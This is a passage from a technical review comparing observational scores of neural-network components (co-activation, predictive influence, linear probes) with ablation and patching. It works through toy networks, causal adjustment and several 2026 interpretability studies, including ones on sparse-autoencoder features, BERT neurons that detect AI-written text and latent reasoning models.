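|---|---|---|---|
| Motion detection | 13.1 | 15.2 | 69.8% |
| Sound localisation | 21.5 | 34.4 | 80.9% |

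More than half of the reported links were false for both tasks, even though the recordings were complete and free of noise. A higher threshold would remove some false links but also some real ones. Some links ran in a direction that the wiring made impossible, which Tehrani-Saleh and Adami attribute to periodic signals. In a transformer, layer order would rule out such links within a forward pass, but not false links in the permitted direction.

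### Features that are active together

Because each learned feature is exactly zero on most tokens, a researcher can use a simpler statistic, the number of tokens on which two features are both active. A co-activation network links pairs of features that are active together more often than chance would predict. Co-activation is symmetric, so it doesn't show the direction of any influence, and two features may be active together only because they respond to the same text. But the absence of co-activation can help researchers interpret a network's weights.

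The virtual weight between two features is the effect that one feature's output would have on the other through the residual stream. Networks represent more features than the stream has dimensions (superposition), so the features' directions overlap and unrelated features can have large virtual weights between them. Interference weights are virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the network's behaviour. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls them a central obstacle to describing a whole network instead of its behaviour on one prompt.

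Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* replaces a model's MLPs with a transcoder, an auxiliary model that approximates them using sparsely active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connected features that were never active together across millions of tokens. The researchers used co-activation statistics to reduce such weights. They suggested that these weights were interference, but had no further evidence for this at the time.

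A count of zero joint activations is weak evidence about how two rare features are related. If each is active on one token in 10,000 and they are independent, the expected number of joint activations in 10 million tokens is only 0.1. But a count of zero does mean that, on those tokens, the first feature never contributed to the second when the second was active, which is a reason to discount a positive weight between them.

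In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested the idea on a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They expanded the model into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, 4,096 transcoder features and output logits, and gave each weight two scores. Effectiveness uses natural forward passes to estimate how much the weight changes the output probabilities. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when they ablate that weight alone.

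For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of token $j$, the effectiveness is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, E\left[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\right]$$

where $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to the token. The expectation is a kind of co-activation statistic, because it is large only if the source is active when the target is a plausible but uncertain continuation. A weight to a token with probability 0.0001 has a hundredth of the effectiveness of a weight one fifth its size to a token with probability 0.5, if the source activations are equal.

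In one example, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The weight's effectiveness was about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", and ablating it confirmed that it was harmful. In a sample of 1,111 weights, those with the highest effectiveness were all helpful, and those with the lowest had almost no effect on the loss. Those in between were a mix of helpful and harmful. Effectiveness measures the size of a weight's effect, so it can't distinguish helpful weights from harmful ones.

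Turner and colleagues found that effectiveness gave similar results to a version of the earlier co-activation scores that they had modified, partly to handle inhibition, where a negative weight keeps a feature inactive. A statistic that requires the features at both ends of a weight to be active misses inhibition, because the suppressed feature is inactive. For example, one feature in the tiny model was active mainly on newline tokens, and its most effective and helpful inputs included negative weights from other whitespace tokens, which stopped it from activating there. To score these inputs, Turner and colleagues removed each weight's contribution to the feature and recalculated the feature's activation, which goes beyond counting natural activations.

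Turner and colleagues also removed weights in order of effectiveness. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss on held-out text by about 0.01 nats from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Pruning by the size of the weights did far worse. The remaining 15% of the 331 million weights is still about 50 million, or 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, so they doubt that a better score would leave a much smaller network. They think a better choice of features is more likely to do so.

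## What prediction shows about necessity

A component is necessary, relative to a stated replacement, if swapping in that replacement changes the behaviour. A predictive-influence score is computed without replacing anything, so it can only be indirect evidence of necessity. The strength of this evidence depends on how the network's components are connected, which is easiest to see in networks small enough to write on one line.

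### Four toy networks

Each of these networks has an output $Y$ and two components, and $A$ is the component to score. The conditional influence of $A$ is how much it adds to the prediction of $Y$ when the predictor already has the other component. Ablation here means setting a component to zero.

**Unused copy.** $A$ and $B$ both equal the same binary feature of the prompt, which is 1 on half of the prompts. The output is $Y = B$, and nothing later in the network uses $A$. Since $A$ always equals $Y$, its marginal influence is 1, but ablating $A$ does not change $Y$.

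**Constant gain.** The output is $Y = A \cdot X$, where $A$ is 1 on every prompt and $X$, the output of another component, is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A constant can't predict anything, so both of $A$'s scores are 0. Zero ablation makes the output 0 on every prompt, but mean ablation changes nothing because $A$ always equals its mean. The head that always signals that a name is due is an example of constant gain.

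In the sign-product example, the output is $Y = A \cdot B$, where $A$ and $B$ are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Knowing $A$ alone leaves both values of $Y$ equally likely, so $A$'s marginal influence is 0. Given $B$, adding $A$ determines $Y$, so $A$'s conditional influence is 1. Ablating $A$ changes the output on every prompt, but half of the changes are positive and half negative, so averaging them would show no effect. Subtracting the wrong answer's logit from the right one's, as Wang and colleagues did, helps to avoid this cancellation because damage then usually has the same sign.

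In a redundant pair, the output is $Y = \max(A, B)$, where $A$ and $B$ again both equal a feature that is 0 or 1. Either component is enough to produce the output, so ablating one changes nothing. Ablating both removes the output wherever it was 1.

| Network | Marginal influence of $A$ | Conditional influence of $A$ | Prompts changed by ablating $A$ | By ablating the other component | By ablating both |
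|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused copy | 1 | 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Constant gain | 0 | 0 | 100% (0% with mean ablation) | 100% | 100% |
| Sign product | 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Redundant pair | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The unused copy and the redundant pair produce identical recordings, in which $A$, $B$ and $Y$ are either all 0 or all 1. No estimator can determine from these recordings whether the network uses $A$, $B$ or both, however many prompts they cover. Ablating $A$ doesn't distinguish the two networks either, because it is harmless in both. A researcher has to ablate $B$, which removes the output in the unused copy and has no effect in the redundant pair. So when a component has a low conditional influence and ablating it is harmless, the two results agree, but the network may still use the component, as the redundant pair uses $A$.

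The result for the redundant pair also depends on the value that replaces $A$. Mean ablation would set $A$ to 0.5, which would raise the output from 0 to 0.5 on half of the prompts, so $A$ would appear to have an effect.

More varied prompts can help. Suppose $A$ and $B$ differ on 10% of prompts, and $A$ is the one that equals 1 on half of those prompts. In the unused copy, the conditional influence of $A$ is still 0, but that of $B$ rises to 0.36. In the redundant pair, both rise to 0.18. The recordings can therefore distinguish the two networks, but only because $A$ and $B$ differ on some prompts.

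### When observation gives the interventional answer

In the earlier example of two heads, $Y = A + B$, where the heads' outputs $A$ and $B$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. On prompts where the first head happens to output 1, the average of $Y$ is $E[Y \mid A = 1] = 1.8$.

If a researcher forces $A$ to be 1 on every prompt, the second head keeps its usual average of 0:

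$$E[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(A = 1)] = 1 + 0 = 1$$

The extra 0.8 comes from $B$, which tends to be high on the same prompts. If the correlation were 0, both answers would be 1.

This calculation assumes that $A$ has no effect on $B$. Suppose instead that the second head is in a later layer and computes $B = 0.8A + e$, where $e$ is independent of $A$ and has variance 0.36. The recordings have the same distribution as before, but forcing $A$ to be 1 now raises $B$ to 0.8 on average, so the interventional answer is 1.8, which matches the observed average. We need information beyond the recordings, such as the layer order, to distinguish the two networks.

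In general, the observed and interventional averages agree when $A$ and $Y$ have no common causes. This condition is hard to meet inside a network because every component depends on the prompt, and choosing the prompts at random doesn't meet it. Wang and colleagues filled in the objects in their sentences at random, so comparing sentences about a drink with sentences about a bag gives the causal effect of the object on the output. But that effect includes every route through the network, so the comparison doesn't show how much of it goes through one head.

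### Adjusting for common causes

Researchers who can't run experiments often adjust for common causes instead. Let $Z$ be a set of variables that accounts for everything affecting both $A$ and $Y$, and that $A$ itself doesn't affect. Then

$$E[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(A = a)] = E_Z\big[\,E[Y \mid A = a, Z]\,\big]$$

The inner average compares only prompts with the same $Z$. The outer average weights these inner averages by how common each value of $Z$ is across all prompts. The plain observed average uses the same inner averages but weights them by how common each value of $Z$ is among prompts where $A = a$.

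When the two heads are in the same layer, $Z$ can be the second head's output. The inner average is $E[Y \mid A = 1, B = b] = 1 + b$. Over all prompts, $b$ averages 0, which gives the correct answer of 1, while over prompts with $A = 1$ it averages 0.8, which gives 1.8. If the second head is in a later layer, adjusting for it is a mistake, because the formula would again give 1 and leave out the effect $A$ has through $B$.

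Adjustment also requires $A$ to keep varying once $Z$ is fixed, a requirement statisticians call positivity. If $A$ never equals $a$ on prompts with a particular value of $Z$, the inner average has no data and the formula is undefined there.

The requirement becomes harder to meet as the correlation rises. Once $B$ is fixed, the variance left in $A$ is $1 - \rho^2$. If other components add independent noise to $Y$, a regression needs about $1/(1 - \rho^2)$ times as many prompts to estimate the effect of $A$ as it would with independent heads. That is 2.8 times as many at a correlation of 0.8 and 50 times at 0.99, while at a correlation of 1 no number of prompts is enough.

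### Why adjustment fails in a residual network

A residual network violates positivity by design. At a given position, an MLP reads the residual stream $h$ and outputs $m = g(h)$, and the later layers receive $h + m$. The stream $h$ is a common cause of $m$ and the network's output, because it determines $m$ and also reaches the output directly through the residual connection. Adjusting for this common cause means fixing $h$, which leaves only one possible value for $m$. The inner average $E[Y \mid m = a, h]$ is then defined only for $a = g(h)$, the value the MLP produces anyway.

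A one-number example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose $m = 2h$ and the recorded output always equals $3h$. Three different rules fit every recording exactly:

| Rule for the output | Output after setting $m$ to 0 |
|---|---|
| $Y = h + m$ | $h$ |
| $Y = 3h$ | $3h$ |
| $Y = 1.5m$ | $0$ |

Ablating the MLP would remove two thirds of the output under the rule $h + m$, none of it under $3h$, and all of it under $1.5m$.

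Adjusting for only part of the stream, such as a few directions, lets $m$ vary, but the remaining variation comes from the parts of $h$ that the adjustment left out. Those parts also reach the output directly, so they are still common causes of $m$ and $Y$. This partial adjustment gives the right answer only if the omitted parts affect $Y$ through the MLP alone, and the recordings can't confirm that.

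Another response is to use the known architecture. Since later layers receive only the sum $h + m$, the output must have the form $Y = G(h + m)$, at least when the streams at other positions stay fixed. That rules out $3h$ and $1.5m$ as general rules in the example. A researcher could fit $G$ to recorded pairs of $h + m$ and $Y$, then evaluate it at $h + \tilde a$ to predict the effect of replacing $m$ with $\tilde a$. This works only if $h + \tilde a$ is close to naturally occurring streams, which is a demanding condition for a vector with 768 coordinates. The fitted $G$ would also only approximate the network's later layers, which the researcher could run directly on $h + \tilde a$.

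A full adjustment also leaves no variation in an attention head's output. A head reads from earlier positions, so its output could vary while the stream at the final position is fixed. But those earlier positions also affect the model's output through other heads, so a full adjustment has to include them, and all the positions together determine the head's output. In practice, the stream at the final position may be enough to determine it, since beyond the first layers that stream probably identifies the whole prompt, which is the saturation problem again.

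Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the direct route around a component is also a problem for patching. They call this route a bypass and note that the residual stream gives every component one. Patching can at least break the link between $h$ and $m$, which is impossible with recorded data.

### Regression on randomised ablations

A researcher can keep the regression and create the missing variation by experiment. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, do this with a method called COAR (component attribution via regression). For a single input, they ablate a random subset of components, record the output, and repeat this many thousands of times with new subsets. They then fit a linear model

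$$\hat Y = b + \sum_i w_i\, k_i$$

where $k_i$ is 1 if the network kept component $i$ in that run and 0 if they ablated it. The weight $w_i$ is the component's score.

Like predictive influence, this score comes from a regression that predicts the output. But the input stays fixed, and the predictors are the experimenter's random choices of which components to keep. The input can't affect those choices, so there is no common cause to adjust for. Each component is also sometimes present and sometimes absent, whichever others are present.

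Ablating random subsets of components can distinguish the unused copy from the redundant pair. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are both 1 on a prompt, and the experimenter ablates each independently with probability $\alpha$. In the redundant pair, the output is 1 whenever $A$ remains. Without $A$, it is 1 only if $B$ remains, which has probability $1 - \alpha$. The regression therefore gives $A$ a score of $\alpha$, which is 0.1 if the experimenter ablates a tenth of the components at a time. In the unused copy, $A$ scores 0. Ablating only $A$ would give it a score of 0 in both networks. The advantage of random subsets shrinks quickly with more redundancy, since each of three interchangeable components would score $\alpha^2$, or 0.01.

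Shah and colleagues tested the fitted linear models by predicting the effects of random ablations that they hadn't used for fitting. For ResNet-50, an image classifier, they treated 22,720 convolutional filters as components and ran 100,000 ablations, each of a random 5% of them. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the measured outputs, compared with 0.34 for predictions that added up the effects of ablating each filter alone. For a vision transformer with 82,944 components, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.65. The linear models predict notably well given that, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, the linear form is clearly wrong for such networks.

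They also used the scores to choose which components to remove. Ablating eight of the 22,720 filters lowered accuracy on images of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% without reducing overall accuracy. This is more direct evidence of necessity than any natural-variation score provides, but it still depends on what replaces the ablated weights. Their main experiments set the weights to zero, and they warn that this "does not remove" a component in any neutral sense, because it shifts later activations away from their usual values. The method also needs many thousands of altered runs for each input, while recording natural activations needs one unmodified run.

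### Which claims recorded data support

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that interpretability researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. Their position paper sorts evidence using the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three rungs:

- association, which covers statistics of a system that nobody has altered;
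- intervention, which covers the average effects of changing something;
- counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different.

Evidence for a weaker claim doesn't by itself justify a stronger one. The main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If the activations in some layer predict refusal, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. The prediction doesn't show that changing the activations would change the behaviour, because an earlier layer might represent another concept that affects both the activations and the refusals. If overwriting the activations does change how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim that effect for the conditions tested, but can't conclude that this is the only mechanism behind refusal.

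Predictive influence measures association, whichever estimator a researcher uses. It can support the claim that a head's output explains, for example, 60% of the variance in the logit difference on a stated set of prompts, with a stated predictor. Claiming that the head "drives" or "controls" the logit difference would require an intervention. The same is true of conditional influence, because it too depends only on the recorded distribution.

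Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often published claims exceed their evidence. They assigned a rung to each claim's method and a rung to its wording. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used wording from a higher rung than the method. The figure fell to 47.0% when they stopped counting cases that rested only on conventional phrases, such as "the circuit". The gaps were largest for claims based on observation. Of these 36 claims, 23 used wording two rungs too high, for example by saying that a model "encodes" something because a classifier could predict it from the model's activations.

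These figures are rough. Claude Opus 4.5 made the original annotations, and seven language models (including Opus 4.5 again) classified the same claims as a check. Their agreement on how strong each claim was scored 0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The study measured only how a reader might interpret the wording, and Joshi and colleagues say the results aren't evidence that the underlying findings are wrong.

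They place necessity on the counterfactual rung because it concerns what would have happened on a specific input without the component. They say ordinary patching can't answer such questions because it lacks the required structural model. This seems too strict for a trained network. A counterfactual has to hold the background circumstances fixed, and if the input is the only source of randomness, as in Asiaee's account, those circumstances are just the prompt. Rerunning the same prompt with a different activation therefore gives the exact answer for that prompt and that replacement.

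The distinction between averages and single cases still matters, as the sign product shows. In that example, $E[Y \mid A = 1]$ and $E[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(A = 1)]$ are both 0, and so are the corresponding averages for $A = -1$. Observation and intervention agree, and $A$ appears to have no effect in either case. Yet reversing the sign of $A$ reverses the output on every prompt. To assess necessity, a researcher should measure the change on each prompt first, then average its size or its square.

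### Causes that interventions miss

A defender of natural variation can reply that interventions miss causes too. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024), by a co-author of the position paper, describes two ways this happens. One is overdetermination, where several causes are each sufficient for the same effect, as in the redundant pair. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause.

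Preemption means that one cause prevents another from having its effect. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, hers breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Wang and colleagues found similar backups in GPT-2 small, attention heads whose importance became clear only after the researchers ablated the heads that normally perform the task.

Mueller notes that there are documented examples of preemption in language models, but when he wrote there were none of simultaneous overdetermination in large models. Components that contribute to the same effect usually add to one another, so ablating one still makes a measurable difference. Perfectly redundant pairs may therefore be rare. But even partial redundancy can make ablation understate a component's influence, because two components that each push a later one close to its maximum will both appear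 weak when ablated alone.

Marginal influence detects both members of the redundant pair, but it gives the unused copy the same score, so these failures don't make association a better test. Mueller rejects a return to correlation because it would add such false positives. He recommends both ablating a component where it is active and activating it where it is not. In the redundant pair, setting $A$ to 1 on a prompt where both components are 0 turns the output on. In the unused copy case, it does nothing. This intervention therefore distinguishes the two cases, which neither the recordings nor ablating $A$ can do.

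Mueller also points out that a component $A$ may not affect the output even if it strongly affects a later component that strongly affects the output, because $A$ may also trigger a mechanism that cancels the change. High scores for both connections therefore don't show that $A$ is necessary.

### Interaction effects in patching

The two directions of patching, noising (corrupted activation into clean run) and denoising (the reverse), also measure different things. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the effects differ by an interaction term. Write $Y(x, m)$ for the output when the prompt is $x$ and the component's activation comes from prompt $m$. With $a$ for the clean prompt and $a'$ for the corrupted one,

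$$\underbrace{Y(a,a) - Y(a,a')}_{\text{noising}} = \underbrace{Y(a',a) - Y(a',a')}_{\text{denoising}} + \mathrm{INT}$$

The interaction term INT measures how much the component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. Small networks with two components make this concrete. Both components are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the researcher patches only $A$:

| Output | Noising effect | Denoising effect | INT |
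|---|---|---|---|
| $A + B$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\max(A, B)$ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| $A \cdot B$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Noising misses a component when another can substitute for it, and denoising misses a component that works only together with another. The term is zero whenever the effects of the component and its bypass add up, as they do in the sum. It also tends to be small when the two prompts are very similar, because the activations then change little.

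Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the term on 1,000 pairs of indirect object prompts in GPT-2 small, using sentences with three unrelated names as the corrupted version. Head 9 in layer 9, one of the heads that copy the right name, had a denoising effect of 2.575 on the logit difference, the highest of all 144 heads. Its noising effect was only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. Nine heads that handle repeated names and earlier tokens showed the opposite pattern. All nine were among the top 26 heads by noising effect, but only one was by denoising effect, because restoring one of these heads does little when the heads it works with are still corrupted.

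The choice of corrupted prompt affected how closely the two rankings agreed. Their rank correlation was about 0.51 with the three-name sentences and 0.92 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names. In GPT-2 medium, a larger model, the correlation with the three-name sentences was 0.15. A natural-variation score could therefore disagree with one form of patching but agree with the other, so a single patching experiment is a weak standard for judging such a score.

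Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, finds a related difference between patching and ablation. In his simplified model, the decision depends on the sign of a sum, to which each component $i$ contributes $\beta_i \alpha_i(x)$ on input $x$. Patching component $i$ from prompt $x_A$ into prompt $x_B$ changes the sum by

$$\beta_i\big(\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)\big)$$

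whereas removing the component changes it by $-\beta_i \alpha_i(x_B)$. Patching thus measures the contrast between two prompts, and ablation measures the level on one prompt. Neither puts a limit on the other.

For example, suppose two components each contribute 2 on prompt $x_A$ and −1 on prompt $x_B$, so the sums are 4 and −2. Patching either component from $x_A$ into $x_B$ gives $2 - 1 = 1$, which flips the decision. Ablating either one on $x_B$ leaves −1, which doesn't. Each component therefore looks decisive under patching but dispensable under ablation, even though neither compensates for the loss of the other.

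Khemais doesn't discuss predictive influence, but his distinction helps explain what it can detect. Like patching, a natural-variation score depends on differences between prompts. For the constant gain, which has a contrast of zero and a level of 1, the score therefore agrees with patching and mean ablation but not with zero ablation. The model treats the components' contributions as independent, but Khemais shows that this is wrong when removing a head changes the input to the MLP in its own layer.

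How necessary a group of heads is can depend heavily on the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues lowered the logit difference by 4.75 when they patched corrupted activations into the 26 heads of the published indirect object circuit, but by only 3.68 when they did this to all 144 heads. The 118 heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact, since replacing their activations alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit's activations are corrupted, those heads push the network towards the wrong name, and replacing their activations too raises the logit difference by about 1.08.

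Individual heads can change in the same way. Head 2 in layer 10 had an effect of 0.05 in the intact network and 0.31 after the researchers ablated the main name-copying heads. But three of the four backup heads that most resemble those name-copying heads had about the same effect either way, so similar behaviour doesn't establish that one head replaces another. Because recorded activations come only from the intact network, they can show that two heads vary together, but not what either would do if the other were removed.

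## Observational scores compared with ablation and patching

The toy networks don't show how often the two kinds of score disagree in trained models. Several studies from 2026 computed both kinds on the same model. None used a nonparametric predictor, and most used a linear probe, which is a linear classifier or regression that predicts some quantity from recorded activations. Most of the studies therefore test only the simplest way of using natural variation.

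### Learned features in four language models

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* comes closest to testing predictive influence, because its recorded scores predict the model's own output instead of a label. Guo and colleagues took sparse autoencoder features from one layer each of GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts came from eleven short tasks, such as naming a country's capital, adding two numbers and identifying the indirect object. They measured behaviour as the log-probability of the answer, rescaled within each task so that one unit is one standard deviation.

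They chose features on 7,063 prompts using disentangled feature importance, which converts correlated variables into independent ones before scoring them. They then tested 756 feature-task pairs on prompts from a separate set of 1,755.

For each pair, they made two predictions of what zero ablation would do. The first uses only recorded data. A probe regresses the output on the feature's strength at the final position, and the predicted change is the slope times the average amount by which ablation alters that strength. The second prediction uses gradients:

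$$\alpha = E\big[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\big]$$

Here $H$ is the residual stream at every position after the first, $\Delta(H)$ is the change that the ablation makes to it, and $F$ is the behaviour measure. Guo and colleagues call $\alpha$ the intervention's attribution. They compute it as in attribution patching, but with an ablation in place of a second prompt.

They then ablated the features one at a time and compared both kinds of prediction with the actual change on each prompt.

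| Model | Ablations | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1,795 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10,727 | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29,180 | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,782 | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe scores worse than chance at predicting signs, in large part because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as a wrong sign. The probe uses only the final position, so it predicts no change for the many features that are never active there.

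The breakdown by feature is a fairer test, although it compares the probe with the attribution rather than with the actual ablations. The probe's prediction and the attribution were both large enough to matter in 331 of the 756 pairs, and they had the same sign in 217 of those (66%). That is better than chance but well below the gradient's record. Even when the signs matched, the probe's prediction was larger than the attribution by a median factor of 7.5 to 11, depending on the model.

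Guo and colleagues also fitted probes to each feature's average over all prompt positions. This removed nearly all the zero predictions, but the probes still disagreed in sign with the attribution for about 16% of features in Llama, 34 to 40% in GPT-2 and roughly half in the two Gemma models.

### Why the probe and the gradient differ

Guo and colleagues prove that the difference between the probe's prediction $\rho$ and the attribution $\alpha$ has exactly three parts:

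$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

The first, $s$, is the difference between the slope of a line fitted across prompts and the model's average local slope. It is zero if the output is a linear function of the activations. The second, $c$, comes from everything that varies with the feature across prompts but that the intervention does not change in the same way, and from changes the intervention makes at positions the probe leaves out. The third, $e$, arises when the size of the change and the model's sensitivity to it vary together.

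The first two made up 89 to 98% of the combined size of the three. A nonparametric predictor could reduce $s$, because it does not have to fit a straight line to the data. But it could not remove $c$ in general, because $c$ reflects the same shared dependence on the prompt that makes observed and interventional averages differ.

The third term is small compared with the probe's error but large compared with the effect of the ablation itself. For zero ablation, the attribution splits into a mean-activation term and a covariance term:

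$$\alpha = \underbrace{-\sum_t E[z_t]\,E[\Gamma_t]}_{M} \;\underbrace{-\sum_t \mathrm{Cov}(z_t, \Gamma_t)}_{C}$$

At position $t$, $z_t$ is the feature's activation and $\Gamma_t$ is the rate at which the output changes as that activation rises. The term $M$ is the effect the ablation would have if $z_t$ and $\Gamma_t$ were unrelated. The term $C$ corrects for features that are active mainly on the prompts where the model responds to them.

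Suppose a feature has activation 1 on a tenth of the prompts and 0 on the rest. The sensitivity is 0.5 where the feature is active and −0.1 elsewhere, so it averages −0.04. The mean term is $-0.1 \times (-0.04) = 0.004$, which suggests that ablation would slightly raise the output. But ablation changes the output only on prompts where the feature is active, so its average effect is $-0.1 \times 0.5 = -0.05$. The covariance term of −0.054 accounts for the difference.

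Cases like this were common. The covariance term was larger than the mean term in 52% of the estimates for GPT-2, 34% for Gemma-2-2B, 39% for Gemma-2-9B and 17% for Llama. Adding it to the mean term reversed the estimate's sign in 26%, 17%, 18% and 4%, respectively. Sparse features are especially prone to this because their activations vary widely relative to their average. Attention heads produce some output on every prompt, so their covariance terms may be smaller, but Guo and colleagues tested only learned features.

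### Choosing which features to ablate

A score can identify the right features even if it gets the size of their effects wrong. Guo and colleagues tested this in 28 combinations of model and task. For each, they selected up to ten features by one of six rules and ablated them together on held-out prompts. The average effects below are calculated from the differences and model averages they report.

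| Selection rule | Size of the average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Attribution (gradients) | 1.07 |
| Disentangled feature importance | 0.58 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.35 |
| Rank test | 0.14 |
| Correlation | 0.12 |
| Probe slope | 0.01 |

The gradient rule beat correlation, the rank test and the probe slope in all 28 combinations. Its lead over disentangled importance is uncertain because the interval for the difference included zero, and in Gemma-2-2B the features chosen by disentangled importance had the larger effect.

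Disentangled importance uses no gradients, so an effect nearly five times that of correlation is encouraging for methods that rely on natural variation. However, the comparison was not quite fair, because the disentangled scores came from the large selection set, while the correlations came from at most 160 prompts per task. Guo and colleagues also designed this comparison after seeing their main results.

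Disentangled importance was poor at ordering the features on its own shortlist. Guo and colleagues steered the model by adding a multiple of each feature's direction at the final position, then checked whether each score ranked the feature with the largest response first. With a small step, disentangled importance succeeded in 4 of 28 cases, compared with about 3.3 expected from random choice, and the gradient succeeded in all 28. With a step as large as the feature's maximum activation, disentangled importance succeeded in 3 cases and the gradient in 16. The gradient had an advantage because it used the same prompts as the steering test.

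In one example from Gemma-2-9B, disentangled importance ordered features poorly. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the top-ranked feature out of 39 changed this to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, although it changed the stream only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues picked the example afterwards to illustrate the difference, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

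### Neurons that predict AI-written text

A group of components can predict a label well and still be almost dispensable. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) looked for the parts of BERT that distinguish AI-written text from human writing. BERT places a summary token at the start of each text, and the stream at that token has 768 numbers in each of 12 layers. Blicharz and Grunwald call each of these 9,216 numbers a neuron.

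The data covered six generators, including GPT-4 and GPT-2, with 3,750 human and 3,750 AI texts for each. One probe, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero, selected 53 to 92 neurons in each fit. A second probe, fitted to all 9,216 neurons, served as a fixed detector with an accuracy of 90.5 to 98.8%. A probe limited to the most consistently selected neurons reached 86.5 to 97.2%, so as a group these neurons distinguish human from AI text almost as well as the full set.

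Replacing the selected neurons' values with their averages barely reduced the detector's accuracy, which fell by 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points for five of the six generators and by 1.06 points for Cohere's model. Patching had a clearer effect. When Blicharz and Grunwald copied the selected neurons' values from an AI text into a human text of the same kind, the detector relabelled 1.07 to 8.15% of the human texts as AI. Patching random sets of the same size did this for 0.08 to 0.79%, so the selected neurons were about 10 to 16 times as effective. Copying values from human texts into AI texts relabelled 0.65 to 5.74% of the AI texts as human, 7 to 12 times the rates for random sets.

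Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the signal is redundant, describing it as "easy to inject, hard to erase". That fits a group of neurons with high marginal influence and low conditional influence. But part of the contrast between patching and ablation comes from the replacement value. The detector computes a weighted sum of the neurons' activations before it assigns a label. Since half of the texts are human and half are AI, each neuron's overall average activation lies midway between its two class averages. Patching in activations from a donor text of the other class therefore shifts the sum, on average, twice as far as mean ablation does. Individual donors also differ from their class average, which can move a few more texts across the threshold.

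A drop in accuracy measures new errors minus corrected labels, while the flip rate counts label changes in one direction only. More than nine in ten human texts kept their label, although Blicharz and Grunwald call the neurons sufficient to drive the detector's predictions.

Blicharz and Grunwald edited recorded activations and passed them straight to the detector, without running BERT's later layers on the edited values. Their results therefore show what the detector depends on, but not what BERT's own computation depends on.

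### Readable steps in latent reasoning models

Some language models, called latent reasoning models, reason without writing out their steps. They feed internal vectors, called latent thoughts, back into themselves several times before answering. Earlier researchers decoded these thoughts into words and found what looked like a search through a graph, or the intermediate results of a calculation.

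Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested whether such patterns indicate how the model reaches its answer. They trained two kinds of latent reasoning model, Coconut and CODI, from GPT-2 small. One control had the same training schedule as Coconut but replaced the fed-back vectors with fixed learned tokens. Another was a Coconut model trained on the schedule's stages in a partly mixed order. The table gives each model's accuracy on graph problems and school arithmetic before and after the thoughts were removed.

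| Model | Graph, with thoughts | Graph, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-token control | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

On the graph problems, Coconut's thoughts increasingly favoured nodes on the way to the target, as the search account predicts. The fixed-token control showed the same pattern even though it feeds nothing back, and removing the thoughts made almost no difference to either model. On arithmetic, correct intermediate results were easier to decode from the control than from CODI, but removing the thoughts lowered CODI's score by 16.2 points and the control's by only 5.0. What could be read from the thoughts therefore did not show how much each model depended on them.

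These readouts match activations to known reasoning steps and do not predict the model's output, so they are not predictive-influence scores. Like those scores, though, they can pick up information that the model doesn't use.

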